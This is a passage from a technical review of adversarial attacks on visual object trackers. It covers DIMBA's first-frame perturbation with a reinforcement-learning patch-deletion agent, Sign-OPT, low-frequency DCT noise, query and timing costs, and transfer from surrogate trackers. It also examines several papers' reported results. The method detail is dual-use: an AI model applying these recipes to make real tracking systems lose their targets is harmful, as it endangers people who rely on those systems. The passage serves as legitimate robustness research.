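where A and R come from the clean clip and A\* and R\* from the altered one. The clean clip scores 1. If noise lowers the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.45 and raises R from 1 to 3, the score is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The paper's definitions leave some doubt about this score. The formula for R adds up the frames in which the tracker still overlaps its object, but the algorithm favours noise that raises R, which makes sense only if R counts failures. The formula for A uses the true boxes, but a real attacker would have to use the tracker's clean output instead, as in the IoU attack.

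DIMBA starts with noise that is stronger than necessary and reduces it later. Half of the starting candidates come from a search that repeats three steps:

1. The attacker adds 15 random Gaussian patterns, one at a time, to the current first frame and runs the tracker on each result.
2. If a pattern beats the best score so far, the attacker adds it to half of the previous search direction. This carry-over is called momentum, and it stops the search from changing course completely after every lucky draw.
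3. The attacker moves every pixel value half a level up or down, depending on the sign of the new direction at that pixel.

The attacker makes half of the 30 candidates by taking first frames from other videos and using the parts that stand out visually as texture. The best 20 candidates go on to the next stage. The search ends when the tracker fails more often than on the clean clip, or when the largest change to a pixel value reaches 64 out of 255.

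### Deleting noise that doesn't matter

Much of the heavy noise, such as noise in a corner far from the object, has little effect. Yin and colleagues divide the first frame into a 16 by 16 grid and train a small neural network, the agent, to choose which patches of noise to delete. At each step, the agent takes in the remaining noise and picks the patch that seems to matter least. The attacker removes the noise there and runs the tracker again.

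The agent's reward for a deletion is 0.4 · A_before/A_after + 0.6 · R_after/R_before. If the deletion changes nothing, both ratios are 1 and so is the reward. If the tracker recovers, A rises, R falls and the reward drops below 1. The agent therefore maximizes its total reward by deleting as many patches as it can without helping the tracker recover. The network is an actor-critic. The actor output picks the patch, and the critic output estimates how much reward is still to come, which makes training more stable.

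The agent stops deleting when it picks a patch it has already removed, or when the attack has weakened too much. The limit on weakening is loose, because if the full noise lowered the accuracy to 0.30, the agent can continue until the accuracy is back at 0.45.

Deleting patches lowers the L1 and L2 norms and raises SSIM, but leaves the L-infinity norm unchanged as long as one pixel with the largest change remains. On PrDiMP50, a version of PrDiMP with a 50-layer network, using the agent reduced both the number of queries needed to reach a given noise level and the resulting overlap. When Yin and colleagues later deleted patches at random, the overlap was mostly higher than when the agent chose them.

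### Shrinking the noise with Sign-OPT

The last stage reduces the strength of the remaining noise. It adapts a method for image classifiers by Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*. For a clean image x₀ with the correct label y₀, a classifier f and a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

This is the distance the attacker must move in direction θ before the classifier makes a mistake, so the smallest perturbation lies in the direction with the smallest g. The attacker can measure g(θ) by binary search, but each search takes tens of queries. Estimating how g changes with θ would take a new search for every trial direction.

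Sign-OPT needs only one query per trial direction. Suppose g(θ) is 10. The attacker tilts θ slightly by a random vector u and tests the image at distance 10 in the tilted direction. If the classifier gets it wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. If it gets it right, the boundary is further away. The query gives the sign of the change in g but not its size. After K such tests, the attacker computes

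ĝ = (1/K) · Σ sign(g(θ + ρu_k) − g(θ)) · u_k,

where ρ is a small number, and moves θ a step in the opposite direction. Each signed vector points at least slightly towards larger g. These parts add up in the sum, while the other parts of the random vectors mostly cancel. According to Cheng and colleagues, this takes a fifth to a tenth of the queries of earlier methods.

A tracker has no class label for an attack to change, so Yin and colleagues define success by how badly it tracks. Their g(θ) is the smallest distance along direction θ at which the noise still degrades tracking about as much as the heavier noise does. They use 100 random directions per round, for up to 60 rounds.

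The binary search works only if the attack fails below some distance and succeeds above it. Cheng and colleagues note that even for classifiers this holds only in a small region. It may hold less often for trackers, since slightly more noise in the template can by chance put a tracker back on its object.

### Results against the IoU attack

Yin and colleagues tested six trackers on OTB100. ADNet is trained by reinforcement learning and moves its box in small steps, and TrTr is a transformer tracker from 2021. The table gives success scores in percent, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

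| Victim tracker | Clean | Random noise | IoU attack | DIMBA | One-Shot (uses gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 69.6 | 65.2 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 25.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 66.1 | 59.4 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| DaSiamRPN | 65.8 | 63.9 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 37.6 |
| PrDiMP50 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 28.1 |
| ADNet | 63.7 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 31.0 |
| TrTr | 71.5 | 68.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 41.9 |

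DIMBA is about two points stronger than the IoU attack on four trackers and two to three points weaker on the other two. The averages are almost equal, at 50.1 for DIMBA and 50.4 for the IoU attack. So on OTB100, noise in one well-chosen frame can do as much damage as noise in all the later frames.

Random noise lowers the scores by 2 to 7 points, while DIMBA lowers them by 9 to 25, so most of the effect seems to come from DIMBA's search. But Yin and colleagues don't state how strong their random noise was. The One-Shot Attack uses gradients to alter the same frame and does 1.4 to 3 times as much damage as DIMBA, which gives an idea of how much gradients help.

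PrDiMP50 loses the most on OTB100, although it keeps updating its filter. But DIMBA lowers PrDiMP50's success score by only 4.3% on UAV123, a set of drone videos, and by 6.6% on LaSOT, less than for any other tracker tested there. This may be because the tracker's updates gradually correct for a bad first frame, which would help most in long videos.

On VOT2018, the tracker gets a new template after every failure, so the attacker must also alter each restart frame. Expected average overlap was lower under DIMBA than under the IoU attack for SiamRPN++ (0.121 against 0.129) and ADNet (0.104 against 0.113), but higher for DaSiamRPN, PrDiMP50 and TrTr.

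### Is the noise imperceptible?

Yin and colleagues call DIMBA's perturbations imperceptible, but their limit of 64 is a quarter of the pixel range and more than six times the limit in SPARK and RTAA. Most pixels probably change by much less than 64. Each step of the momentum search changes a value by 0.5, so the change reaches 64 within 128 steps only if every step goes in the same direction. If the steps were independent, most would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.5 × √128 ≈ 6, though momentum makes it larger.

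In a separate test, random noise lowered PrDiMP50's success score from 0.695 on clean video to 0.663.

| DIMBA's noise setting | Success | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 16 | 0.587 | 0.833 |
| Limit 32 | 0.551 | 0.810 |
| Limit 48 | 0.498 | 0.700 |
| Limit 64 | 0.511 | 0.763 |
| SSIM 0.92 | 0.522 | 0.821 |
| SSIM 0.84 | 0.445 | 0.809 |
| SSIM 0.76 | 0.453 | 0.813 |

DIMBA's two-point lead over the IoU attack on PrDiMP50 is doubtful, because its main results appear to combine the best outcomes of two different settings. The main success score, 44.5%, matches the row for an SSIM of 0.84, while the main precision score, 70.0%, matches the row for a limit of 48. Each is the lowest value in its column. At the stated limit of 64, the tracker's success score is 51.1% under DIMBA and 46.5% under the IoU attack, so DIMBA is the weaker attack at that setting.

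Someone who looks closely at a frame with an SSIM of 0.84 would probably notice the noise, but could easily miss it during playback at 30 frames per second, when the frame is on screen for a thirtieth of a second. However, a person is more likely to study the first frame than any other, because someone marks the object in it.

A later version of the paper gives the noise limit as 8 instead of 64. Noise that weak would be hard to see, but the percentages in the text for VOT2018, UAV123 and LaSOT are unchanged. In the table above, noise with a limit of 16 does less than half the damage of the main result (0.108 against 0.250), so a limit of 8 is unlikely to match it. It is unclear how strong the noise behind the published scores was.

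### Why a smaller search space helps

DIMBA still draws its random directions from the space of all pixel patterns, which makes the Sign-OPT estimate very rough. If g is smooth, the cosine of the angle between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient is about √(2K/πm), where m is the number of pixel values. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has m = 921,600. With K = 100, the cosine is 0.008, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. Using 1/64 as many dimensions would raise the cosine eightfold, to 0.066, but this helps only if the smaller space still contains effective noise.

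Low-frequency patterns form such a space. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of cosine waves. For one colour channel X of n by n pixels, the coefficients are

V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) · N(j₂) · Σ X(i₁, i₂) · cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/n] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/n],

where the sum runs over all pixels and the factors N keep the L2 norm the same. V(0, 0) measures the average brightness. Small values of j stand for broad waves and large values for fine ones. In a row of eight pixels, the wave for j = 1 goes smoothly from light to dark, while the wave for j = 7 changes sign at every pixel.

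To make low-frequency noise, the attacker draws random coefficients for values of j up to rn, sets the others to zero and applies the inverse transform. When r = 1/8, only 1/64 of the coefficients remain, and the finest wave is 16 pixels from crest to crest.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. Random noise of a given L2 norm fooled the classifier most often when r was about 1/8 and least often when all frequencies were included. They also restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, to low frequencies. At r = 1/8 it still succeeded on every image, but with 2.5 times the mean squared error of the unrestricted attack. At r = 1/32 it succeeded on only 56% of the images. The low-frequency space thus contains plenty of effective noise, but an attack restricted to it needs somewhat stronger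 noise.

The advantage might come from having fewer dimensions rather than from low frequencies as such. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tests this by limiting attacks to low, medium, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Guo and colleagues report that high frequencies alone did not give the same benefit. Still, the rule that lower is better may be too simple, because *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports that adversarial noise is also substantial in the finer components within the low-frequency bands.

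These studies tested classifiers, but there are reasons to expect a similar effect in trackers. A tracker resizes its search region to a fixed size, and when this shrinks the image, it averages out fine noise but leaves broad waves intact. Low-frequency noise also stays better aligned with a moving object if the attacker reuses noise from an earlier frame. When the object moves by one pixel, a wave with a two-pixel period is exactly reversed relative to it, while a wave with a 16-pixel period shifts by only a sixteenth of its period. Guo and colleagues also found that low-frequency noise can get past JPEG compression, which helps when the attacker's frames are compressed before they reach the tracker.

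*QEBA* (2020) describes a decision-based attack on classifiers that draws its trial directions from the low-frequency part of the DCT. A DIMBA attacker could draw the 100 directions in each Sign-OPT round from the same low frequencies.

### Searching along orthogonal waves

Hou and colleagues find their noise only by querying the tracker. In each round, they prepare a set of orthogonal vectors, sample from the low-frequency DCT space and rebuild the noise from the samples. The attack doesn't need a pretrained generator or later frames, so it can in principle run on live video.

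Hou and colleagues cite *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which describes an attack on classifiers that changes an image along orthogonal vectors. These vectors are at right angles to one another, so a step along one does not undo a step along another. The attacker picks a wave q of unit length from an orthogonal set and tries adding a small multiple εq to the image, or subtracting it if that doesn't work. They keep a change if it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and never use the same wave twice. Because the waves are orthogonal, T successful steps give a total L2 norm of exactly ε√T. For example, 100 steps of length 20 give a norm of 200, whereas 100 steps in the same direction would give 2,000.

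For 98% of the DCT waves, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the classifier's confidence, compared with 73% for single pixels. An attacker could run the same test against a tracker, using the overlap between boxes instead of the confidence.

Random patterns in a space with a million dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. Choosing exactly orthogonal patterns matters more in a small space, where new random patterns soon begin to overlap with earlier ones.

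### What the low-frequency attack achieves

Hou and colleagues attacked SiamRPN++, DiMP, TrTr and GRM, a transformer tracker from 2023. The table gives success scores on clean and attacked video, and the SSIM of the attacked frames.

| Victim tracker | OTB100, clean / attacked | SSIM | NFS30, clean / attacked | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 / 0.163 | 0.862 | 0.509 / 0.134 | 0.871 |
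| DiMP | 0.671 / 0.257 | 0.877 | 0.614 / 0.166 | 0.864 |
| TrTr | 0.683 / 0.160 | 0.867 | 0.559 / 0.114 | 0.863 |
| GRM | 0.701 / 0.165 | 0.853 | 0.644 / 0.194 | 0.869 |

SiamRPN++'s score of 0.163 is what it would get if it tracked normally for the first 23% of every video and then lost the object permanently. On VOT2018, SiamRPN++ lost its object 1,247 times and DiMP 941 times, compared with 250 and 85 times under the IoU attack. GRM does no better on long videos, where its success score on LaSOT falls from 0.699 to 0.194. DiMP is the most robust on OTB100 but has no clear advantage on NFS30.

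### Better search or stronger noise?

On OTB100, SiamRPN++ has a success score of 0.499 under the IoU attack and 0.163 under the low-frequency attack. Hou and colleagues compare the two attacks by the tracker's success and precision but don't list the strength of the noise in each, so some of the gap may come from stronger noise in the low-frequency attack.

The gradient attacks did less damage than the low-frequency attack. CSA reduces the success score to 0.324, and EUSA, which uses one trained perturbation for many videos, reduces it to 0.236. Precision is 0.191 under the low-frequency attack and 0.327 under RTAA, which was measured in separate tests of the LRR defence. An attacker with full access to the network can do everything that an attacker who sees only the boxes can do, so at equal noise strength the best gradient attack should be at least as damaging. Either these gradient attacks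 were far from the best possible, or the low-frequency noise was stronger.

An SSIM of about 0.86 doesn't rule out strong noise, because SSIM is not very sensitive to broad waves. It compares two pictures in small windows, and within one window a broad wave is almost a uniform change in brightness. If a window has an average brightness of 120 and the noise raises every pixel by 20, its SSIM only falls to 0.99. Random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 20 has the same L2 norm, but it lowers SSIM to about 0.82 in a window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 30. Low-frequency noise can therefore be much stronger than pixel noise at the same SSIM. The effect is smaller for waves about as long as the window is wide.

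This also makes SSIM a poor basis for comparing the low-frequency attack with AMGA or DIMBA.

There is some evidence that the search itself matters. Hou and colleagues ran the attack on devices of different speeds. It left a success score of 0.423 when run on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small single-board computer that managed fewer queries, and 0.216 on a laptop's processor. If any strong low-frequency noise were enough, the number of queries would hardly matter. But each successful query may also add noise, so the faster device may produce a stronger perturbation as well as a better one.

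Preparing the vectors in advance makes the attack faster but weaker. SiamRPN++'s expected average overlap was 0.077 with prepared vectors and 0.020 with vectors generated during the attack. For GRM, the figures were 0.071 and 0.009.

Stronger noise probably explains much of the lead over the IoU attack, though we can't tell from these figures how much. The most useful control would be random low-frequency noise with the same L2 norm. Such noise often fooled classifiers in the tests by Guo and colleagues, so it might lower the tracking scores considerably without any search.

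### Decision-based attacks in 2026

*DTP-Attack* (2026) applies a decision-based search to a related problem, predicting where road vehicles will go next. Like the Boundary Attack, it moves along a decision boundary, but it alters a vehicle's path instead of an image. The search space is much smaller than an image's, since a path of 20 positions has only 40 coordinates. The attack outperformed earlier black-box methods, and its results varied little across 100 scenarios, whereas the IoU attack sometimes fails to finish after an unlucky start. Part of its advantage may come from looser limits, because the score-based methods it outperformed had to keep the altered path physically realistic.

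*Distractors are the Real Enemy*, from November 2026, uses gradients and transfer to attack trackers based on SAM 2. These trackers might also be vulnerable to query attacks. As in DIMBA, noise in the marked first frame could keep influencing SAM 2 through its memory. The outlines SAM 2 produces would also give an attacker more detailed feedback than the four coordinates of a box.

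## How many queries an attack needs

The IoU attack and DIMBA both run the victim tracker many times, but each DIMBA test processes more frames. An IoU attacker submits one altered frame and reads one box, so each test is a frame query. A DIMBA attacker alters the first frame and has to run the whole clip to see the effect, so each test is a clip run, which means processing 599 frames on a 600-frame clip.

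On this clip, an attack that needs 100 clip runs makes the tracker process about 60,000 frames, five times as many as an attack that needs 12,000 frame queries, despite its lower query count.

DIMBA, the attack by Yin and colleagues, runs the whole clip each time, but an attacker could save work by stopping each run early. Its score lowers the weight of frames by 10% roughly every second, so the first 20 seconds account for about 88% of the total weight.

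### The IoU attack's own figures

Jia and colleagues report an average of 21.2 queries per frame for SiamRPN++, 31.4 for DiMP and 54.2 for LTMU. They don't break these averages down, but their algorithm includes the steps that use queries. The attacker needs one query to get the clean box and at least one to check that the heavy-noise image misleads the tracker. Each round then takes one query per candidate, plus at least one to check that the step towards the heavy noise lowers the overlap score. If a round had five candidates and two trial steps, it would take seven queries, and 21.2 queries would allow fewer than three rounds.

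The search can be this short because each round builds on the last. Jia and colleagues found that the noise grew steadily from round to round without changing direction much. Carrying over noise from the previous frame probably also saves queries, but they don't report how many the attack needs without it.

An attack that makes 21.2 queries per frame needs about 10,000 queries for an average NFS30 video of 479 frames and about 89,000 for an average VOT2018-LT video of 4,200 frames. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries to converge on a single image.

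Attacking LTMU takes 2.6 times as many queries as attacking SiamRPN++. The search stops as soon as the box has moved far enough, so LTMU's boxes probably move less in response to the same noise. The query count is a poor predictor of the final damage, though. LTMU takes more queries to attack than DiMP but loses more of its success score on OTB100.

### The figures from DIMBA

Yin and colleagues compared the two attacks on SiamRPN++ and reported the average number of queries per video. The table shows their averages divided by each benchmark's approximate mean video length.

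| Benchmark | Mean length in frames | IoU attack, per video | Divided by length | DIMBA, per video | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 590 | 81,460 | 138 | 43,295 | 73 |
| LaSOT | 2,500 | 228,570 | 91 | 186,285 | 75 |
| UAV123 | 915 | 129,802 | 142 | 108,901 | 119 |
| VOT2018 | 356 | 96,890 | 272 | 98,792 | 278 |

By this count, DIMBA uses 47% fewer queries on OTB100 and 16 to 19% fewer on UAV123 and LaSOT. It uses 2% more on VOT2018, where the attacker must also alter every restart frame.

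Yin and colleagues report that the IoU attack needs 138 queries per frame on OTB100, 6.5 times the 21.2 that Jia and colleagues report for the same tracker. Yin and colleagues may have used a stricter overlap threshold, a higher noise limit or more candidates per round. They probably didn't use a fixed number of queries per frame, because their average ranges from 91 to 272 across benchmarks.

A few very long searches could also explain the gap. If 589 frames of a video take 21 queries each and one more takes 69,000, the average is 138 per frame. The IoU attack sometimes gets stuck in long searches like this.

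*Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* provides some independent support for the lower figure. It lists the IoU attack's running time as 150 milliseconds per frame on SiamRPN++ and 212 on DiMP. Dividing these times by the query counts from Jia and colleagues gives about 7 milliseconds per query for both trackers, which is plausible on a modern graphics card. At 138 queries per frame, SiamRPN++ would have to process more than 900 frames per second, far above its normal speed, unless the attacker ran many candidates through the network at once.

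### What did Yin and colleagues count?

Yin and colleagues don't say whether a DIMBA query is a frame or a clip run, and neither reading fits everything in their paper.

If the reported queries are clip runs, the listed settings could explain the large numbers. The momentum search tests 15 patterns in each of up to 128 rounds, or up to 1,920 in total. The Sign-OPT stage tests 100 directions in each of up to 60 rounds for 20 candidates, which makes up to 120,000 clip runs, not counting the binary searches. An average of 43,295 would be reasonable if many searches stopped early.

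But this reading can't be right, because the attack would take too much computing time. On LaSOT, running a 2,500-frame clip 186,285 times would mean processing about 466 million frames per video. At 7 milliseconds per frame, one video would take 38 days, and all 280 test videos would take about seven years split across the four graphics cards that Yin and colleagues used.

The figures also grow with video length, as a count of frames would. LaSOT videos are 4.2 times as long as OTB100 videos, and DIMBA's count is 4.3 times as high on LaSOT.

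If each query is one frame, however, 43,295 queries cover only about 73 runs of an average OTB100 clip, and a single Sign-OPT round needs 100 runs. The experiments must then have used far fewer trials than the listed settings, or much shorter clips. Frames are still the more likely unit, but the saving over the IoU attack is hard to trust because the count doesn't match the described method.

It is also unclear whether the counts include the runs on video clips used to train DIMBA's patch-deleting agent. An attacker can pretrain the agent once and reuse it on many videos, but the algorithm also fine-tunes it on each new video.

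### The claimed costs

Yin and colleagues also compare the attacks in big-O notation, which describes how the amount of work grows, ignoring constant factors. They put the IoU attack at O(KNL), where K is the number of rounds per frame, N the number of candidates per round and L the number of frames. They put DIMBA at O(KN + C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on L. This suggests that DIMBA takes no more work on a long video than on a short one.

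The second formula has no L only because it counts clip runs instead of frames. Each of DIMBA's KN trials is a clip run, so the attack processes O((KN + C)L) frames. With four rounds of five candidates on a 600-frame clip, the IoU attack processes about 20 × 600 = 12,000 frames, the same number as twenty clip runs. K and N also have different values in the two attacks, and DIMBA's KN is large because its last stage uses 100 directions per round.

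The formula does describe one real advantage of DIMBA. The attacker creates and stores noise for a single frame, however long the video is.

### From queries to milliseconds

A video at 30 frames per second shows a new frame every 33 milliseconds. An attacker who alters live video must finish the noise for each frame before the next one arrives, as *SPARK* states.

The number of queries that fit between two frames is the tracker's speed divided by the video's frame rate. At 300 frames per second, a tracker allows 10 queries per frame of a 30-frame-per-second video. For the same video, SiamRPN++ would have to process 636 frames per second to allow 21.2 queries per frame, and LTMU would have to process 1,626 to allow 54.2. A tracker that only just keeps up with live video can run once per frame, and that run is needed for its actual output.

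Hou and colleagues measured the time per frame, in milliseconds, for the IoU attack and for both versions of their low-frequency attack.

| Victim tracker | IoU attack | Low-frequency, vectors generated during attack | Low-frequency, vectors prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 150 | 128 | 56 |
| DiMP | 212 | 143 | 51 |
| TrTr | 611 | 156 | 62 |
| GRM | 649 | 134 | 53 |

None of these attacks keeps up with video at 30 frames per second. The IoU attack takes 4.5 to 20 times as long as that frame rate allows. At 649 milliseconds per frame, a 16-second clip of 479 frames takes more than five minutes. The low-frequency attack with prepared vectors comes closest and could handle video at 16 to 20 frames per second, but it does less damage than the slower version, as the previous section described.

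Preparing the vectors in advance saves 72 to 94 milliseconds per frame, more than half of the total. Much of the slower version's time therefore goes into making noise rather than running the tracker, so an attack with fewer queries isn't necessarily faster. The time spent making noise may explain why the slower version takes about as long on GRM as on SiamRPN++, while the IoU attack takes more than four times as long on GRM.

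An attacker with several copies of the tracker could save time by testing all candidates of a round in parallel. The rounds must still run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. The attacker could also search for noise on one frame for 150 milliseconds and apply it four or five frames later. The IoU attack reuses old noise as a starting point, but its tests don't show how well the noise would work after such a delay without further search.

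### A Raspberry Pi, a phone and a laptop

Hou and colleagues also ran the low-frequency attack on the CPU and GPU of three devices. Each cell gives the number of queries, then the tracker's success score under attack. A lower score means more damage.

| Device | Processor | Vectors generated during attack | Vectors prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4B | CPU | 35.21 / 0.423 | 58.92 / 0.406 |
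| | GPU | 22.54 / 0.405 | 31.70 / 0.412 |
| iPhone 14 Pro | CPU | 66.25 / 0.288 | 111.38 / 0.274 |
| | GPU | 61.88 / 0.306 | 95.34 / 0.325 |
| Laptop | CPU (Intel i7-12700H) | 89.77 / 0.216 | 166.31 / 0.221 |
| | GPU (Nvidia RTX 3060) | 105.21 / 0.212 | 197.52 / 0.211 |

The table gives no unit for the queries. Faster devices complete more queries, so the attack probably had a fixed amount of time. If the figures are queries per second, the laptop's graphics processor runs at most 6.6 queries per frame of video at 30 frames per second, and the Raspberry Pi runs between 0.75 and 2. That would be surprisingly fast for a Raspberry Pi running a network as large as SiamRPN++. The figures are even harder to explain if they are queries per frame of live video.

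More queries help the attack most when they come from a faster device. Going from the Raspberry Pi's CPU to the laptop's multiplies the queries by 2.5 and halves the tracker's success score. Preparing the vectors in advance multiplies the queries by 1.4 to 1.9 on the same device, but changes the success score by no more than 0.02 and sometimes raises it. A query with a prepared vector evidently achieves less than one with a fresh vector.

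The attack also does slightly more damage on the Raspberry Pi's GPU than on its CPU, even though it uses only about two thirds as many queries, so differences of 0.02 between rows may be noise.

### Searches that don't finish

Average query counts and times leave out the worst cases. When Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the IoU attack against ROMTrack on UAV123 videos, they stopped some runs after 48 hours. After a restart, those runs finished in less than two hours.

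For a UAV123 video of average length, 48 hours is more than three minutes per frame. At the 649 milliseconds per frame measured for GRM, another transformer tracker, the whole video would take about ten minutes. Even two hours, the upper limit for the restarted run, would be twelve times as long.

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues capped the steps towards the heavy-noise image at ten to save time. With this cap, the attack lowered ROMTrack's success score from 0.697 to 0.669 at a noise limit of 8,000, to 0.655 at the original limit of 10,000 and to 0.636 at 12,000, so allowing more noise still made the attack stronger. They don't report an uncapped result on the same videos, so it is unknown how much the cap weakened the attack.

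For a live attack, a hard cap on queries per frame matters more than a low average. An attacker who averages 20 queries per frame but occasionally needs 10,000 will miss many frames during those long searches. Jia and colleagues and Yin and colleagues report averages, but the share of frames on which the attack succeeds within 10, 20 or 50 queries would be more informative.

### Asking about the same frame twice

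An IoU attacker has to test every candidate from the same tracker state, but an ordinary tracker updates its state with each frame. The attacker must therefore either stop the tracker from storing anything or restore its earlier state after each query.

Suppose the last box was at x = 100 and the first candidate moves it to x = 110. If the tracker keeps this result, the attacker tests the second candidate under different conditions, with the search region centred 10 pixels further to the right. If the tracker then outputs a box at x = 112, the attacker can't tell whether the second candidate is a strong perturbation or most of the error came from the first.

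In the pseudocode that Jia and colleagues published, every box comes from the same tracker, and no step saves or restores the tracker's state. Their released code is for SiamRPN++, whose state is the easiest to restore. Its template stays fixed, so the attacker only has to restore the position and size of the last box. They don't explain in the paper how they handled DiMP and LTMU, which have much more state to restore.

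If the attacker can restart the tracker but not restore it to an earlier state, they can replay the video up to the current frame before each query. At 20 queries per frame, attacking a 600-frame clip normally makes the tracker process about 12,000 frames. With replays, the tracker must process 299 earlier frames before each query on frame 300, and the total for the clip rises to about 3.6 million frames, 300 times as many. In general, replaying multiplies the number of frames processed by about half the number of frames in the clip.

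### Trackers that update as they run

If a tracker learns from each frame, an attacker has to restore more than the last box between queries. DiMP's state also includes its current filter and the stored samples it learns from. If the attacker restores only the box, noisy copies of the same frame can enter those samples and change the filter.

This could make the attack look stronger or weaker than it is. The filter might learn from misplaced boxes and drift away from the object, or it might adapt to the noise. In either case, the queries would partly determine the damage, and the final video might affect a fresh copy of DiMP that receives each frame only once differently. Replaying the video on a fresh copy would be a simple check.

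Many transformer trackers carry information between frames as well. As Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe, MixFormer uses a confidence score to decide when to replace an additional template taken from recent frames. ROMTrack stores template features from the previous frame as variation tokens and feeds them into the next frame. Without restoring the tracker's state between candidates, the features from one candidate would influence the box for the next.

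LTMU adds a re-detection module and a learned component that decides when to update. SAM 2 would be affected very quickly, because if its state isn't restored between queries, six queries could fill all the recent-frame slots in its memory with altered versions of a single frame.

An attacker who runs their own copy of the tracker can save its complete state before each search and reload it for every candidate, letting the tracker keep its update only after choosing the final version of the frame. Copying the state takes some memory and time, but no extra queries.

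DIMBA avoids the problem because it restarts the tracker for every run of the clip. The attacker needs the recorded clip and a way to restart the tracker with the same box, but doesn't have to pause the tracker partway through.

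## Carrying perturbations from one model to another

An attacker who builds a perturbation on a surrogate doesn't need to query the victim tracker, so they never have to pause it, restart it or run it twice on the same frame. They also get no feedback from it, so the attack works only if the surrogate and the victim make similar mistakes.

### Why a perturbation can carry over

Let L_v(x) be a loss that is high when the victim tracker does badly on frame x, and let L_s(x) be the same for the surrogate. For a small perturbation δ,

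L_v(x + δ) ≈ L_v(x) + ∇L_v(x) · δ.

The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient ∇L_v, so they follow the surrogate's gradient ∇L_s instead. A step of length c in that direction raises the victim's loss by about

c · ‖∇L_v‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The step does damage if the gradients point in similar directions and the victim is sensitive to small changes, which means that ‖∇L_v‖ is large.

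A perturbation can transfer even if the surrogate's gradient is only slightly similar to the victim's. A search region of 255 by 255 pixels with three colour channels has 195,075 values, so random noise typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with any given direction. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the victim's, a step along it has a twentieth of the effect of a white-box step of the same length, but over 20 times the effect of random noise of that length.

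Optimising harder on the surrogate can make transfer worse. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 and tested the altered images on other classifiers. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier misclassified.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
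|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and gradients from nearby images | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |

A ten-step attack fools ResNet-50 twice as often as a one-step attack but fools every other classifier less often. The extra steps probably exploit details that only ResNet-50 has. Momentum averages the gradients of successive steps, which cancels some of those details, and sampling gradients at nearby images cancels more. In every row, the vision transformers ViT and Swin are harder to fool than VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50.

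### What the surrogate and the victim may share

Two trackers can have the same backbone, the network that turns pixels into features. They may even start from identical weights, because trackers usually start from a backbone already trained to classify images. A perturbation that distorts one tracker's features should then distort the other's.

Shared training data could help perturbations transfer even if the backbones differ, because networks that learn from the same videos may rely on the same cues. If the attacker hides such a cue, both trackers perform worse.

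The crop determines the scale and position at which the noise reaches the network. Suppose the attacker designs noise for a 255-pixel search region centred on the last box. If the victim cuts out a larger region and shrinks it, the noise arrives at the wrong scale and loses its finest detail. The crops can also drift apart during the video, since each tracker centres its search region on its own last box.

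Finally, trackers may share the type of output head, which turns features into a box. The attacker computes the loss from the surrogate's outputs. If the attack lowers the scores of candidate boxes on the object, a victim that ranks similar candidates will probably lose the object too. A victim with a different head may still find the object from the same distorted features.

These parts are hard to study separately, because trackers with the same head often have the same crop and training data as well.

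### Generators trained on SiamRPN++

In CSA, the attacker trains a network to produce perturbations, so that attacking a new frame takes a single pass. Yan and colleagues trained this generator on GOT-10k videos with SiamRPN++ as the surrogate. For each search region, they find the candidates that SiamRPN++ considers likely to be the object on the clean image. The generator then learns to minimise three terms:

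- The cooling loss, max(f₊ − f₋, −5), lowers the object score f₊ of those candidates relative to their background score f₋.
- The shrinking loss, max(R_w, −5) + max(R_h, −5), lowers the outputs that set the width and height of the box.
- An L2 term keeps the noise small.

The floor of −5 stops the generator from adding ever more noise to candidates that SiamRPN++ already rejects.

Yan and colleagues then applied the generator to the search regions of three other trackers on LaSOT. Here, UpdateNet is DaSiamRPN with a learned rule for updating its template.

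| Tracker | Clean success | Under CSA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (the surrogate) | 0.496 | 0.180 | 0.316 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.458 | 0.400 | 0.058 |
| UpdateNet | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.066 |
| DiMP | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.067 |

About a fifth of the damage to SiamRPN++ carries over to DaSiamRPN and DiMP. DaSiamRPN has the same type of head as SiamRPN++ but a simpler backbone, while DiMP has the same type of backbone but a completely different head. Both lose about the same amount, so sharing only one of these components doesn't seem to be enough for strong transfer.

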